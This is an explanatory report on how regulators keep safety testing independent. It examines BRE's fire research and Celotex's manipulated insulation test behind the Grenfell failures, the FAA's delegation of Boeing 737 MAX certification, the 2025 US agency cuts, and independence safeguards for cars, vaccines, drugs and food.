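From 1988 the department paid BRE to study real fires and report whether the building rules were working. The budget stayed at about £100,000 a year from 2006 to 2017, although the work became more expensive. In the year to July 2011 BRE reported on 204 fires, so it had about 15 minutes for each. The next contract allowed at most eight site visits a year.

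Most of the reports therefore summarised news stories. In August 2010 a fire spread up the cladding of Sudbury House, a tower block in Wandsworth. BRE's summary mentioned two rescues but not the cladding, although a YouTube video posted that day showed flames spreading up the outside. In January 2012 BRE also missed the spread of fire over the outside of Taplow House, which turned out to have the same brand of panel as Grenfell Tower. BRE nevertheless wrote in its final report for each contract between 2001 and 2015 that the findings had "reaffirmed the overall effectiveness" of the rules.

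In late 2012 the department told BRE to make policy recommendations only when asked. As far as the inquiry knew, the department never asked. David Crowder, a BRE fire investigator, blamed the government's wish to deregulate. Moore-Bick and colleagues agreed that this had hampered BRE, but they also criticised BRE for not warning the department that its findings were becoming unreliable.

The department had already cut short BRE's investigation of a fire that killed six people at Lakanal House, a south London tower block, in July 2009. Eleven days after the fire, Martin wrote that he didn't expect to change the guidance. Two weeks later he told BRE that someone else would have to pay for any more visits. BRE had not yet tested the panels on the outside walls or worked out why the fire had spread downwards as well as up.

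Martin said that the police and the fire brigade were already investigating, and that one fire could have used up the department's resources. But those investigations could mainly show whether the builders had followed the rules, not whether the rules were good enough.

The police and the fire brigade then hired BRE to test the panels themselves. The panels burned so badly that BRE feared a further test would damage its equipment. Crowder told Martin about the results by telephone, but BRE never warned the department in writing. The fire brigade's commissioner suggested telling landlords to check the panels on their tall buildings. Instead, the department sent councils a letter reminding them of the guidance and suggesting they ask their building inspectors if in doubt.

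### A warning that nobody explained

Until after the Grenfell fire, official guidance allowed cladding on tall buildings if its surface was rated Class 0. Manufacturers obtained the rating through small-scale tests of how the surface behaved in a fire. The rating did not show that the material underneath was non-combustible, so a panel with a plastic core between two thin sheets of aluminium could qualify.

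In 2001 BRE built a wall with panels of this kind and tested it at full scale for the department. The wall exceeded the temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test rig, and staff ended the test less than a minute later. In the same research programme, BRE tested 11 products sold as Class 0, and seven did not meet the standard.

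Sarah Colwell, the BRE scientist who led the project, was shocked by the test fire. Yet in her report she called the panel an "aluminium sheet", listed it among the worst performers in some smaller tests, and said only that the matter might need further consideration. BRE's scientists thought they should supply the data and let the department decide what to do. Anthony Burd, the official in charge, apparently thought BRE should explain what the data meant. Neither warned the industry, and the results were not published until after the Grenfell inquiry began.

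A fire scientist in the department could have asked why a product that met the official standard had burned so fiercely and fast. But Burd knew that it had, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain why he did not act. The inquiry found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up and concluded that officials had set the results aside and forgotten them.

BRE also left an important finding out of an earlier report to the department. In 1999 a fire spread up the cladding of Garnock Court, a block of flats in Scotland, and one person died. BRE told the local council, which had hired it, that the panels had probably never met Class 0. Three months later it sent the department a report that omitted this finding and every mention of Class 0. The inquiry thought someone had probably removed them deliberately, but it could not establish who or why.

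A parliamentary committee had recommended that all cladding systems be non-combustible or pass the full-scale test, but the department kept Class 0 and made the full-scale test an alternative to it. This later allowed manufacturers to sell combustible insulation for tall buildings.

### How Celotex passed its fire test

Celotex made a combustible foam insulation called FR5000. Its rival Kingspan dominated the market for insulation on tall buildings, and Celotex needed a pass in the BS 8414 fire test to compete. The test measures how a whole wall performs when a fire burns at its base. A wall fails if the temperature at set heights stays above 600°C for at least 30 seconds during the first 15 minutes.

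The first test took place at BRE's site in Watford on 14 February 2014. The wall had a steel frame, a 12 mm magnesium oxide board, 100 mm of foam, fire barriers and an outer layer of 8 mm cement-based panels. The wall failed when flames rose over the top of the rig after 26 minutes, and BRE stopped the test.

For the second test, Celotex used 12 mm panels over most of the wall. It also added 6 mm magnesium oxide boards, which don't burn, in front of the temperature sensors that would decide the result, and more of them at the top of the rig. It covered these boards with 8 mm panels so that the surface looked almost continuous, but these panels were ruby-coloured and made a visible red band. Celotex did not commission new drawings. The wall passed the test on 2 May 2014.

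BRE's procedures required the officer in charge, Phil Clark, to compare the wall with its drawings and request new drawings if the two differed. Clark said he had not known about the extra boards, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry did not believe him. He had signed for the 8 mm ruby panels, and the man who built the wall said nobody had tried to hide anything. Clark's head camera had also recorded him talking about changing "two things at the same time", although he claimed to know of only one change.

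The inquiry found no evidence that Clark gained anything personally from the pass. BRE had given him no training in independence, and it had gradually become closer to its clients and wanted to help solve their problems. BRE's report on the test did not mention the extra boards or the thinner panels that covered them, although a photograph in it showed the boards.

Celotex renamed the foam RS5000 and advertised it as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height". A BS 8414 result applies only to the exact wall tested. The brochures mentioned this in the small print but described the tested wall incorrectly. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), an organisation formed by councils' building inspectors, issued a certificate for RS5000 that copied Celotex's wording, including a typing error. Six days later, Celotex sent the certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor for Grenfell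 Tower.

The original wall might have passed even without the boards that the report left out. Celotex reports that in April 2018 it tested a wall built as closely as possible to the published description, and that this wall passed. The claim that one pass made the foam suitable for tall buildings in general was more dangerous than the omission. The tested wall had cement-based panels, while Grenfell Tower had aluminium panels with a plastic core, so even an accurate report would not have shown that the tower's walls were safe.

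The National House Building Council, which inspects new homes, objected that the test did not represent the foam in all its uses, and in 2015 it rejected RS5000 on a tall building in Deptford. Like the FDA inspectors who exposed Industrial Bio-Test's invented data, it did not need to repeat the test. But understanding the test was not always enough. The inquiry found that the council, which earned its income from builders, did not want to upset them by revealing how widely they used combustible insulation.

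BRE had also accommodated Kingspan. After a disastrous fire test in December 2007, it told Kingspan privately that the insulation had kept burning after the original flame was out. At Kingspan's request, the official report said only that the wall as a whole had failed. Kingspan kept using a 2005 pass to advertise the insulation, although it had since changed the product.

### Failings that began before privatisation

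BRE made some of the same mistakes when the government owned it. In 1991 a fire spread up the plastic cladding of Knowsley Heights, an 11-storey block near Liverpool, without killing anyone. BRE's report concentrated on the lack of fire barriers behind the panels and did not mention that the panels themselves could burn, apparently because its investigators thought Class 0 meant non-combustible. A government programme had paid for the cladding, and the department's press office asked officials to play down the fire.

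In 1994 the BRE scientist Raymond Connolly tested ten full-scale walls for the department. In one test, fire spread over the full height of a wall with Class 0 panels within 15 minutes. Connolly concluded that small-scale tests did not reflect the danger of a complete wall. The department kept Class 0 in its guidance despite this finding from the government's own laboratory. The inquiry criticised BRE for never alerting the department to the weakness of small-scale tests, but that criticism is hard to reconcile with Connolly's report, which BRE published on the department's behalf.

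Privatisation may have influenced BRE before it happened. Luke Bisby, a fire engineering professor and expert witness at the inquiry, believed that the threat of privatisation in the early 1990s gave BRE reason to prove its value by finding ways to use combustible cladding instead of opposing it (quoted in The Construction Index, *Bisby report sets out Grenfell regulatory failings*, 2022). This is plausible, since the resulting full-scale test later earned BRE money, but Connolly's report shows that BRE's scientists could still produce unwelcome results.

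Private ownership can't fully explain the misleading certificates either, because LABC, which public authorities had created, also accepted wording from the manufacturers it treated as customers. The important question is who the tester has to please, as it was with the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whose clients chose and paid them. Privatisation explains BRE's closeness to manufacturers better than it explains the department's attachment to Class 0, which began before the sale. The inquiry had no similar public laboratory to compare with BRE, so it could not measure the sale's effect.

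The Fire Brigades Union argued in 2022 that dependence on fees had made BRE too willing to please clients, and called for the government to take it back. BRE replied that it had not tested or classified the cladding installed on Grenfell Tower. This left out the insulation, which BRE had tested for Celotex. BRE also said there had "never been any evidence of a conflict of interest" between its advice and its testing. The inquiry's findings contradicted this two years later. When those findings came out, BRE told The Construction Index that it welcomed the report and would work with the government on the new testing regime.

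### The plan for a construction regulator

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would assess products and issue certificates itself. Each certificate would include all the test results that supported it, and manufacturers would have to give the regulator a product's full testing history. Under these rules, Celotex would have had to disclose its failed test, and Arconic, which made Grenfell's cladding panels, would have had to disclose the bad fire test results it had hidden from customers and certifiers since 2005.

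The inquiry also proposed a Chief Construction Adviser, with a staff and a budget, to give ministers expertise of their own. The adviser would raise problems with the building rules without being asked, something the department had told BRE in 2012 not to do.

In its formal response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), the UK government said that it and other organisations had accepted 49 of the inquiry's 58 recommendations in full. The government accepted the other nine in principle, including the one for a single regulator, but decided that the regulator should not test or certify products because this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a dangerous product would indeed have a reason to defend its decision. The government proposed instead to license the private bodies that do this work and make them follow a statutory code. Licensing should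 make careless testing riskier for these bodies, but by itself it doesn't stop manufacturers from choosing and paying their testers.

The government also accepted the recommendation on testing history only in principle. It said buyers should have free access to the results a manufacturer relies on, and the regulator should have the power to demand anything else it considers necessary. A manufacturer doesn't rely on a failed test, so under this plan the regulator may have to suspect that a failed test exists before asking for the results.

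By 10 September 2026, more than nine years after the fire, the new single regulator did not yet exist, and the legislation to create it was still to come. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) says that the Building Safety Regulator, which is to form its foundation, became a separate public body in January. Consultations on product reform closed in May, and the government planned to publish its responses later in the year. It was still recruiting the adviser, whose title now included "Scientific", and expected to appoint one by the end of 2026.

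## Official reviews of US agencies that delegated or cut their own testing

The British government bought its fire advice from a laboratory that manufacturers also paid. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner design, goes further by letting manufacturers' own employees do most of the checking on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, several official reviews examined how this delegation had worked. Investigators had Boeing's internal emails and test records, so they could compare what Boeing employees knew with what reached the FAA. The cuts that began at other federal safety agencies in 2025 differ from delegation and have a much shorter record.

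### How a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the FAA's standards, and the FAA has to find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate that finding to qualified private individuals, and it has done so for more than 50 years. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who worked for the manufacturer or as consultants and dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, created in 2005 and fully introduced by 2009, it delegates to the company as a whole. Boeing has about 1,500 representatives who are supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing appoints, pays and supervises them.

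The FAA intended to delegate routine, low-risk work and review new or safety-critical designs itself. In practice, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA still issues the final certificate and remains responsible for the result.

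The division of work can also change during a project. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks. These figures come from a timeline by the inspector general's office that audits the FAA's parent department (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020).

### What Boeing knew and what the FAA learned

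The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down automatically. Pilots were largely unaware of it. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, and false readings from that sensor contributed to both crashes. On the first of those flights, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it.

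The committee's investigators found several times when people at Boeing had information that could have changed the FAA's view of MCAS or related equipment.

| Date | At Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic" | Nothing |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing concurred | Early briefings presented it as a modification of speed trim |
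| December 2015 | A representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds | About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and an FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed |
| June 2016 | A representative questioned repeated activations after a test pilot had trouble with them | Nothing |
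| 2017 | A representative knew that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the planes | Nothing at the time |

Most of these omissions broke no rule. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to a failure like the one in the simulator within four seconds, so a ten-second response was clearly relevant, but nothing specifically required Boeing to report it. The representatives also had no general duty to pass on their concerns. In the 2016 case, Boeing made minor adjustments and settled the matter internally by deciding that there was "No real requirement violation".

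In a September 2020 letter, Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had not hidden MCAS. It said its employees had named the system to the FAA many times over the years and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided such information. But according to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, the reason for playing the system down was that emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's letter mentioned the decision to keep the name MCAS but not the decision to describe the system differently to outsiders.

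The report's political origin warrants some caution. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its account of the technical failures agrees closely with the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which presents the findings of a panel the FAA set up. The panel's members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and none of the FAA members had worked on certifying the plane.

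### A safety analysis that stopped at an earlier version

The FAA had planned to approve the main MCAS safety documents itself. In November 2016 Boeing submitted its safety analysis of the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved. The FAA accepted the document in December and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the agency rejected a second analysis that covered MCAS, because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the plane in March.

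By then, the safety analysis no longer matched the software. Boeing had designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing analysed an early version with only the high-speed settings and did not update the analysis for the two later versions. Boeing considered the high-speed case the critical one. It also reasoned that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the plane after each.

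The reviewers found information about MCAS scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. Important assumptions about how pilots would react were in internal Boeing sheets that the FAA did not receive. The summary of possible hazards reached the agency too late for its engineers to influence the design. The project produced 88 "issue papers", which the FAA uses to work through questions about a design, but none specifically addressed MCAS.

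Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because an Air Force tanker already had a system of the same name. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The reviewers thought these differences made the airliner's version new, and that Boeing should have pointed this out to the FAA's technical staff.

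They also believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, though they made this judgment already knowing how the planes had crashed. Even if the FAA had kept the right to sign the documents, that might not have been enough, because the documents described an earlier, weaker version of MCAS. An FAA engineer would have needed to know the project well enough to ask what had changed since.

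### Twenty-four engineers for five aircraft

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees in 2019, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. It had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airliner programmes, and some of them were new engineers with little experience of judging whether an aircraft is safe to fly. The same engineers had to approve the work the FAA kept and audit the work it had delegated.

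Under delegation, the manufacturer's representatives are meant to do most of the checking, so the comparison with Boeing's 1,500 representatives proves little by itself. But the FAA's staff could not closely examine even the most important parts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists on the 737 MAX, and that some engineers lacked the technical insight to assess the design because they had been so little involved. Delegation can erode skill, as staff departures and outdated methods can, because engineers who rarely examine a design get little practice at it.

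Boeing's procedures required its representatives to try to settle problems inside the company first. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand an accepted way of meeting a rule, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation. The FAA had wanted its experts to receive fewer routine enquiries, and the arrangement saved time, but it also stopped representatives from raising worries with them informally. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

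The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes two disputes in which FAA managers overruled technical staff who had found a problem and sided with Boeing instead. One was over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and the other over lightning protection on the 787, and more engineers would not have helped in either case. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff took part, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond, though 71% of respondents said their immediate manager supported safety.

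The FAA had received warnings before the crashes. In 2011 the inspector general reported that some FAA offices were not dealing effectively with company representatives who did poor work. In 2015 he found that the agency had no adequate way to decide how many staff it needed to oversee delegation, and that its inspectors often caught paperwork errors instead of dangers. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions warned against a plan to audit designs afterwards instead of checking them in advance, arguing that late audits would probably miss unsafe features. The crashes are not evidence for or against that prediction, because the reorganisation took effect four months after the plane was certified.

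### The case for delegation

The FAA can't easily do the work itself, because certifying a large airliner typically takes about five years and produces a vast number of documents. Most aviation authorities delegate, partly to draw on manufacturers' expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was critical but took no position on whether the ODA programme was desirable. It said the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" as long as the FAA is adequately involved.

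Aviation's safety record is the best argument for delegation. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. Over 20 years, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95%. Delegation was in use throughout, and the ODA programme was fully in place from 2009. This record would be hard to explain if manufacturers' employees routinely approved dangerous designs.

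The low number of deaths is weaker evidence about newly certified designs, because airliners stay in service for decades and many of the planes flying in those years had been certified under the older system. The American figures also leave out the two 737 MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the planes. The FAA grounded both of the Boeing models that the committee examined under the ODA programme, the 787 after battery fires in January 2013 and the 737 MAX after the crashes. Two models are too few to show that delegation made new aircraft less safe, and the committee did not blame all of their problems on delegation or study other manufacturers. But the low number of deaths can't show that the FAA still understood what it was approving, and the agency did not understand MCAS.

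### Powers that the FAA took back

In a February 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the 737 MAX, but that the process had allowed a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also concluded that the structure of Boeing's programme did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the auditors' recommendations. Two were still open in June 2026, including one to change the rule that lets manufacturers update an old design, such as the original 737 that the FAA certified in 1967, without meeting every current standard.

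Congress had already changed the law in December 2020, through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how the system might fail. It gives the FAA a say in who may act as a company's representative, protects representatives' right to speak directly to the agency, and allows fines for supervisors who interfere with their work. These provisions closely match the failures in the MCAS case. But a company can't report a danger it fails to recognise, and the FAA still needs engineers who can understand what companies report.

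The FAA itself decided whether the repaired 737 MAX's design changes met its rules, and completed this work on 18 November 2020. According to HSToday, the agency also made Boeing submit a document explaining how the changes affected the speed trim system and the safety of the whole plane. But taking back the decision did not guarantee that the FAA's evidence was independent. The Senate Commerce Committee found that during this recertification, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Boeing had not disclosed its own 2012 result on pilot reaction time.

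In November 2019 the FAA also withdrew Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. Each finished plane needs its own certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over issuing certificates for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this power, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch the production line. That could be a better use of their time if they do watch it, since many faults are easier to find during assembly than on a finished plane. The change did not give Boeing back the design decisions that the FAA had kept during the repair of MCAS.

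### Research offices and laboratories cut in 2025

The FAA could take back the powers it had delegated, but an agency that dismisses its scientists may not be able to rehire them. In 2025, several US safety agencies began dismissing scientists, and the cuts affected research, approvals and quality checks.

In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which studied the health effects of pollutants and assessed the dangers of chemicals independently of their makers. It planned to move some scientists to the offices that write rules and to a smaller new science office under the EPA administrator. The EPA said the wider reorganisation would save almost $750 million and focus the agency on its core duties. Earlier that month, the Supreme Court had lifted a lower court's order blocking mass layoffs across the government.

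The closure of the EPA's research office weakened the agency's in-house knowledge of chemicals, which it used to question manufacturers' safety studies. Scientists who moved to other EPA offices can still question these studies, but they now work closer to the officials who make the decisions. It is not yet known whether this will make them more useful or less independent. The EPA can still test cars because its vehicle laboratory belongs to a different office.

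The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies dangers at work, lost far more of its staff at first. On 1 April 2025 the health department sent layoff notices to most NIOSH employees, as part of a plan to save $1.8 billion a year by merging offices and removing duplication. The notices reached the laboratory near Pittsburgh that tests and approves respirators. Workplace rules require NIOSH-approved respirators, so private laboratories could not simply take over that work. The layoffs also interrupted a programme that checks coal miners for lung disease.

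A federal judge in West Virginia ordered the department to restore the miners' programme in May 2025, and the health secretary reinstated about 300 NIOSH employees around the same time. In January 2026 the department withdrew the layoff notices of hundreds more. Much of the institute's capacity was cut and then restored within a year. The effect of the interruption on miners will be hard to measure for a long time, because dust usually takes ten years or more to cause lung disease. Reinstatement also can't bring back people who found other work or retired while they waited.

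At the FDA, the same plan cut about 3,500 jobs. The department said it would spare inspectors and the staff who review drugs, medical devices and food. But it cut some of the staff who supported them, and the FDA later brought back some of the laboratory scientists it had dismissed.

In April 2025 the FDA also suspended a programme that checked the laboratories that test milk by sending them prepared samples and comparing their results. The health department said that the FDA had already planned to retire the laboratory running the programme, that the checks would resume at another site, and that milk remained safe. State and private laboratories kept testing the milk itself, but for a time the FDA had less evidence of whether their results were right. If a laboratory's testing got worse during that time, it could go on reporting results that looked normal.

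## Rules that keep safety testing independent in other industries

Regulators of cars, medicines and food guard against bad data by buying products from dealers and testing them, retesting products before sale, rerunning the maker's calculations, or demanding a list of studies before anyone knows the results. Each method makes one kind of deception harder but costs money.

### Testing cars bought from dealers

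NHTSA buys self-certified cars from dealers, so a maker can't send it a specially prepared one. The agency picks equipment such as child seats at random from factories, warehouses and shops.

Manufacturers know what the test will be because NHTSA gives them the same step-by-step instructions as its laboratories. It suggests that they run the tests more strictly to leave a margin of safety. This helps honest companies, but a dishonest one can use a published test to cheat, as Volkswagen did. NHTSA can change its instructions without notice, which gives it some protection against this.

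The programme is small and has been shrinking. According to NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), compliance testing had $12.5 million in fiscal 2025, and the agency requested $8.5 million for 2026. It wanted to raise spending on defect investigations, which start from complaints and crash reports, from $6.6 million to $10 million. According to a later NHTSA budget document, Congress gave the whole enforcement programme $15.7 million, down from $19.3 million, and the agency's staff fell from the equivalent of 782 full-time employees to 590. The staff cuts partly reversed earlier growth, since USAFacts counted 545 employees in May 2026, only 7.9% fewer than in 2012.

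Compliance tests have led to recalls of more than 3.5 million vehicles and pieces of equipment since 2022. That is a small share of all recalls, which covered more than 35 million in 2024 alone. The share understates the tests' value because makers also fix faults for fear of failing. Nobody can count those faults, so the testing budget is easy to cut.

NHTSA has also had trouble using the tests it pays for and choosing what to test. In November 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported that NHTSA's compliance office had no documented procedures or training for reviewing its contractors' test reports. NHTSA agreed to fix this. In the 1980s GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found that NHTSA had never tested compliance with three of its standards and was leaving out others with worse failure records than many of those it did test. The law requires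 a five-year testing plan but, according to the text reproduced by omb.report, lets the department change its priorities at any time.

NHTSA's crash ratings, which give new cars up to five stars, are a separate programme meant to inform buyers. Automotive Fleet reported that the agency planned to test 48 models from the 2014 model year. According to NHTSA, it chose 45 for 2021, 37 for 2025 and 38 for 2026. Coverage barely changed, at 87% to 89% of new vehicles for 2014, 2021 and 2025, because a rating carries over when a model has no significant changes. Fewer tests therefore don't always mean that a regulator knows less.

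The same programme relies much more on makers for driver-assistance systems such as automatic braking. A car gets a check mark on the government's website if its maker attests that the system passes, and NHTSA verifies a few models: 19 for 2021, five for 2025 and ten for 2026. The agency had planned to add four technologies and a pedestrian-protection test for 2026. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed these changes for a year after the carmakers' trade association asked for a delay. The request was reasonable because the agency had not yet published its pedestrian test procedures. But NHTSA decided to award 2026 models check marks for the new technologies based on makers' attestations, while it was checking its own test procedures for errors.

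### Retesting vaccines before release

A vaccine can't be taken back after it is injected, so European law lets governments require a public laboratory to examine every batch of certain vaccines and blood products before sale. The manufacturer sends samples and a summary of how it made and tested the batch. An official medicines control laboratory then has 60 days to review the summary, repeat some of the most important tests, such as those for potency, and issue a certificate if the batch passes. Other EU countries accept the certificate instead of repeating the tests.

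The rule protects patients from bad batches and false test results. It also keeps government scientists in practice, because they have to run the same difficult tests as the manufacturer, on current products, all year round. FAA engineers lost this kind of experience when they delegated most of their work. Manufacturers pay fees for the testing and also pay to store finished vaccine. To save time, laboratories often test a batch while the manufacturer is still testing it, as they did with COVID-19 vaccines.

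A vaccine disaster shows why the regulator needs to know about failed batches as well. In April 1955 the US government licensed several companies to make Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which was supposed to contain only killed virus, but some of the vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus. It paralysed 164 people and killed ten, including family members and neighbours who caught the disease from vaccinated children. Cutter had found live virus in about a third of its earlier batches and thrown them away. It did not have to tell the government, because companies submitted test records only for the batches they wanted to sell. Each submitted record looked fine by itself, but the full series would have shown that Cutter could not reliably kill the virus. The government afterwards demanded records for every batch.

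European batch release still depends on samples that the manufacturer selects. A company could cheat by sending vials from a better batch, although inspectors visit factories and might catch it. Batch testing also shows only that a batch matches the approved product. When AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine turned out to cause very rare blood clots in 2021, the cause was not a bad batch. Doctors noticed the clots in patients after millions of injections.

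### Rerunning the company's numbers

Before a drug goes on sale, American and European regulators both depend on trials run by its maker, but they ask to see different things. The FDA requires each patient's data in a standard electronic format, so its statisticians can rerun the company's analysis, change the assumptions and look for patients the company left out. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally worked from the company's study reports, which can run to thousands of pages but contain analyses the company chose. European assessors can question these analyses and ask for new ones, but the company carries them out.

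Regulators who have a trial's full data can see results that a published article omits. In 2000, a medical journal published a large trial in which the arthritis drug celecoxib (Celebrex) appeared to cause fewer serious stomach ulcers than older painkillers. The article covered only the first six months. FDA reviewers had the results for the whole trial, which lasted more than a year for some patients. In those results, the advantage in serious ulcer complications had largely disappeared.

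In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues found a similar gap across antidepressants when they compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with the published articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, but 94% of those in the journals appeared positive, because companies had left most of the trials that the FDA had not judged positive unpublished or written them up as successes. The FDA avoided this error without running a trial of its own, which is consistent with Oostrom's results.

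Reanalysing trial data can also raise a false alarm. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, reviewed patient records from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and concluded that the investigators had missed heart problems in ways that favoured the drug. The FDA restricted the drug's use and ordered an independent team at Duke University to judge the cases again. The team's 2013 results largely agreed with the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions. The EMA, which did not have routine access to patient data, had recommended suspending the drug altogether in 2010. A regulator without that access can evidently still be strict, but it is less likely to find out whether its decision was right.

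Patient data are of little use if a doctor made them up convincingly. In a trial of the antibiotic telithromycin with more than 24,000 patients, one doctor in Alabama enrolled about 400 and invented many of their records. FDA inspectors discovered this by visiting her clinic, and she went to prison. Although the agency had the skill and access to find the problem, in January 2003 it let its outside advisers discuss the trial without telling them that the data were in doubt.

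The FDA's method needs many statisticians and doctors, and the agency pays for much of their work with industry fees. In Europe, the EMA started a similar pilot in September 2022, which analyses patient data for about ten applications. Since 2016, with a long interruption, the EMA has also published many of the companies' clinical reports so that outside scientists can examine them. The FDA publishes its reviewers' assessments of approved drugs but generally keeps the companies' data confidential.

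### Registering studies before they start

Even a regulator that reruns every calculation can miss a study it doesn't know about. The European Union tried to close this gap for food, pesticides and other products that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses with Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. The regulation followed a petition against the weedkiller glyphosate, signed by more than a million people, that also objected to the use of industry studies in approvals.

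A company that commissions a study to support an application must now notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of the study's title, purpose, laboratory and planned dates before it begins. The laboratory must also notify EFSA, so EFSA can compare the two sets of notifications. If an application includes an unregistered study or omits a registered one, and the company has no good reason, EFSA rejects the application as invalid. The company can correct this and reapply, but the assessment then starts six months late, which for a profitable product could cost far more than the study.

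This rule addresses cases where a firm runs ten tests and reports only one pass. It costs regulators little, because a database is cheaper than a laboratory. Companies have more paperwork, and an honest mistake can delay them.

In 2023 the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén looked at 35 studies of whether pesticides harm the developing brain, all of which companies had given to the EPA, and found that European authorities had not received nine of them. Companies replied that they had supplied what European rules required at the time. The new rule might still miss some such cases, because companies have to register only studies meant to support an application in the EU, so a study commissioned purely for American regulators could go unregistered.

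Outsiders also can't see the whole register. EFSA publishes a notification only after it receives the related application. If a company abandons a product after getting bad results, those results may never become public. That matters more for similar products that other companies sell than for the abandoned one.

Clinical trial registers have a longer track record, and it is not encouraging. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results within a year of finishing. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had met the deadline and 64% had reported, on time or late. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The government could have imposed fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone. The European food rule has a better chance of working, because EFSA can enforce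 it by not starting the assessment, without taking anyone to court.

The regulation also lets the European Commission ask EFSA to commission a publicly funded verification study when the evidence on a product is seriously disputed. An earlier EU-funded study of genetically modified maize set a precedent. After a French team claimed in 2012 that a type of maize caused tumours in rats, the EU paid for a two-year feeding study that critics and supporters helped plan, and it found no harm. Such a study can answer a question that neither side trusts the other to answer, but it takes years and costs millions of euros, so the law reserves it for exceptional cases. EFSA also needs a laboratory to carry out the study, and if the only ones with the right skills depend on industry clients, public funding alone won't make the study fully independent.

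### Whether fees make a regulator dependent

Until 1992, American taxpayers paid for nearly all of the FDA's drug reviews, and new drugs often waited more than two years for a decision. Congress then let the agency charge companies fees on condition that it met review deadlines, and the agency used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and the EMA gets nearly 90% of its budget from industry fees.

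A fee of this kind differs from what a factory in Gujarat paid its auditor, because a company can't take its application to a more lenient FDA and pays the same whether or not the agency approves the drug. Since 2018, only a fifth of the drug fees have come from applications. The rest come from yearly charges on products already on sale, which are more like a levy that everyone in an industry pays whether or not they have a case before the regulator. This gives the regulator even less reason to please a particular company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gets nearly all its money from the companies it regulates, combines yearly charges on reactors with hourly fees for specific work.

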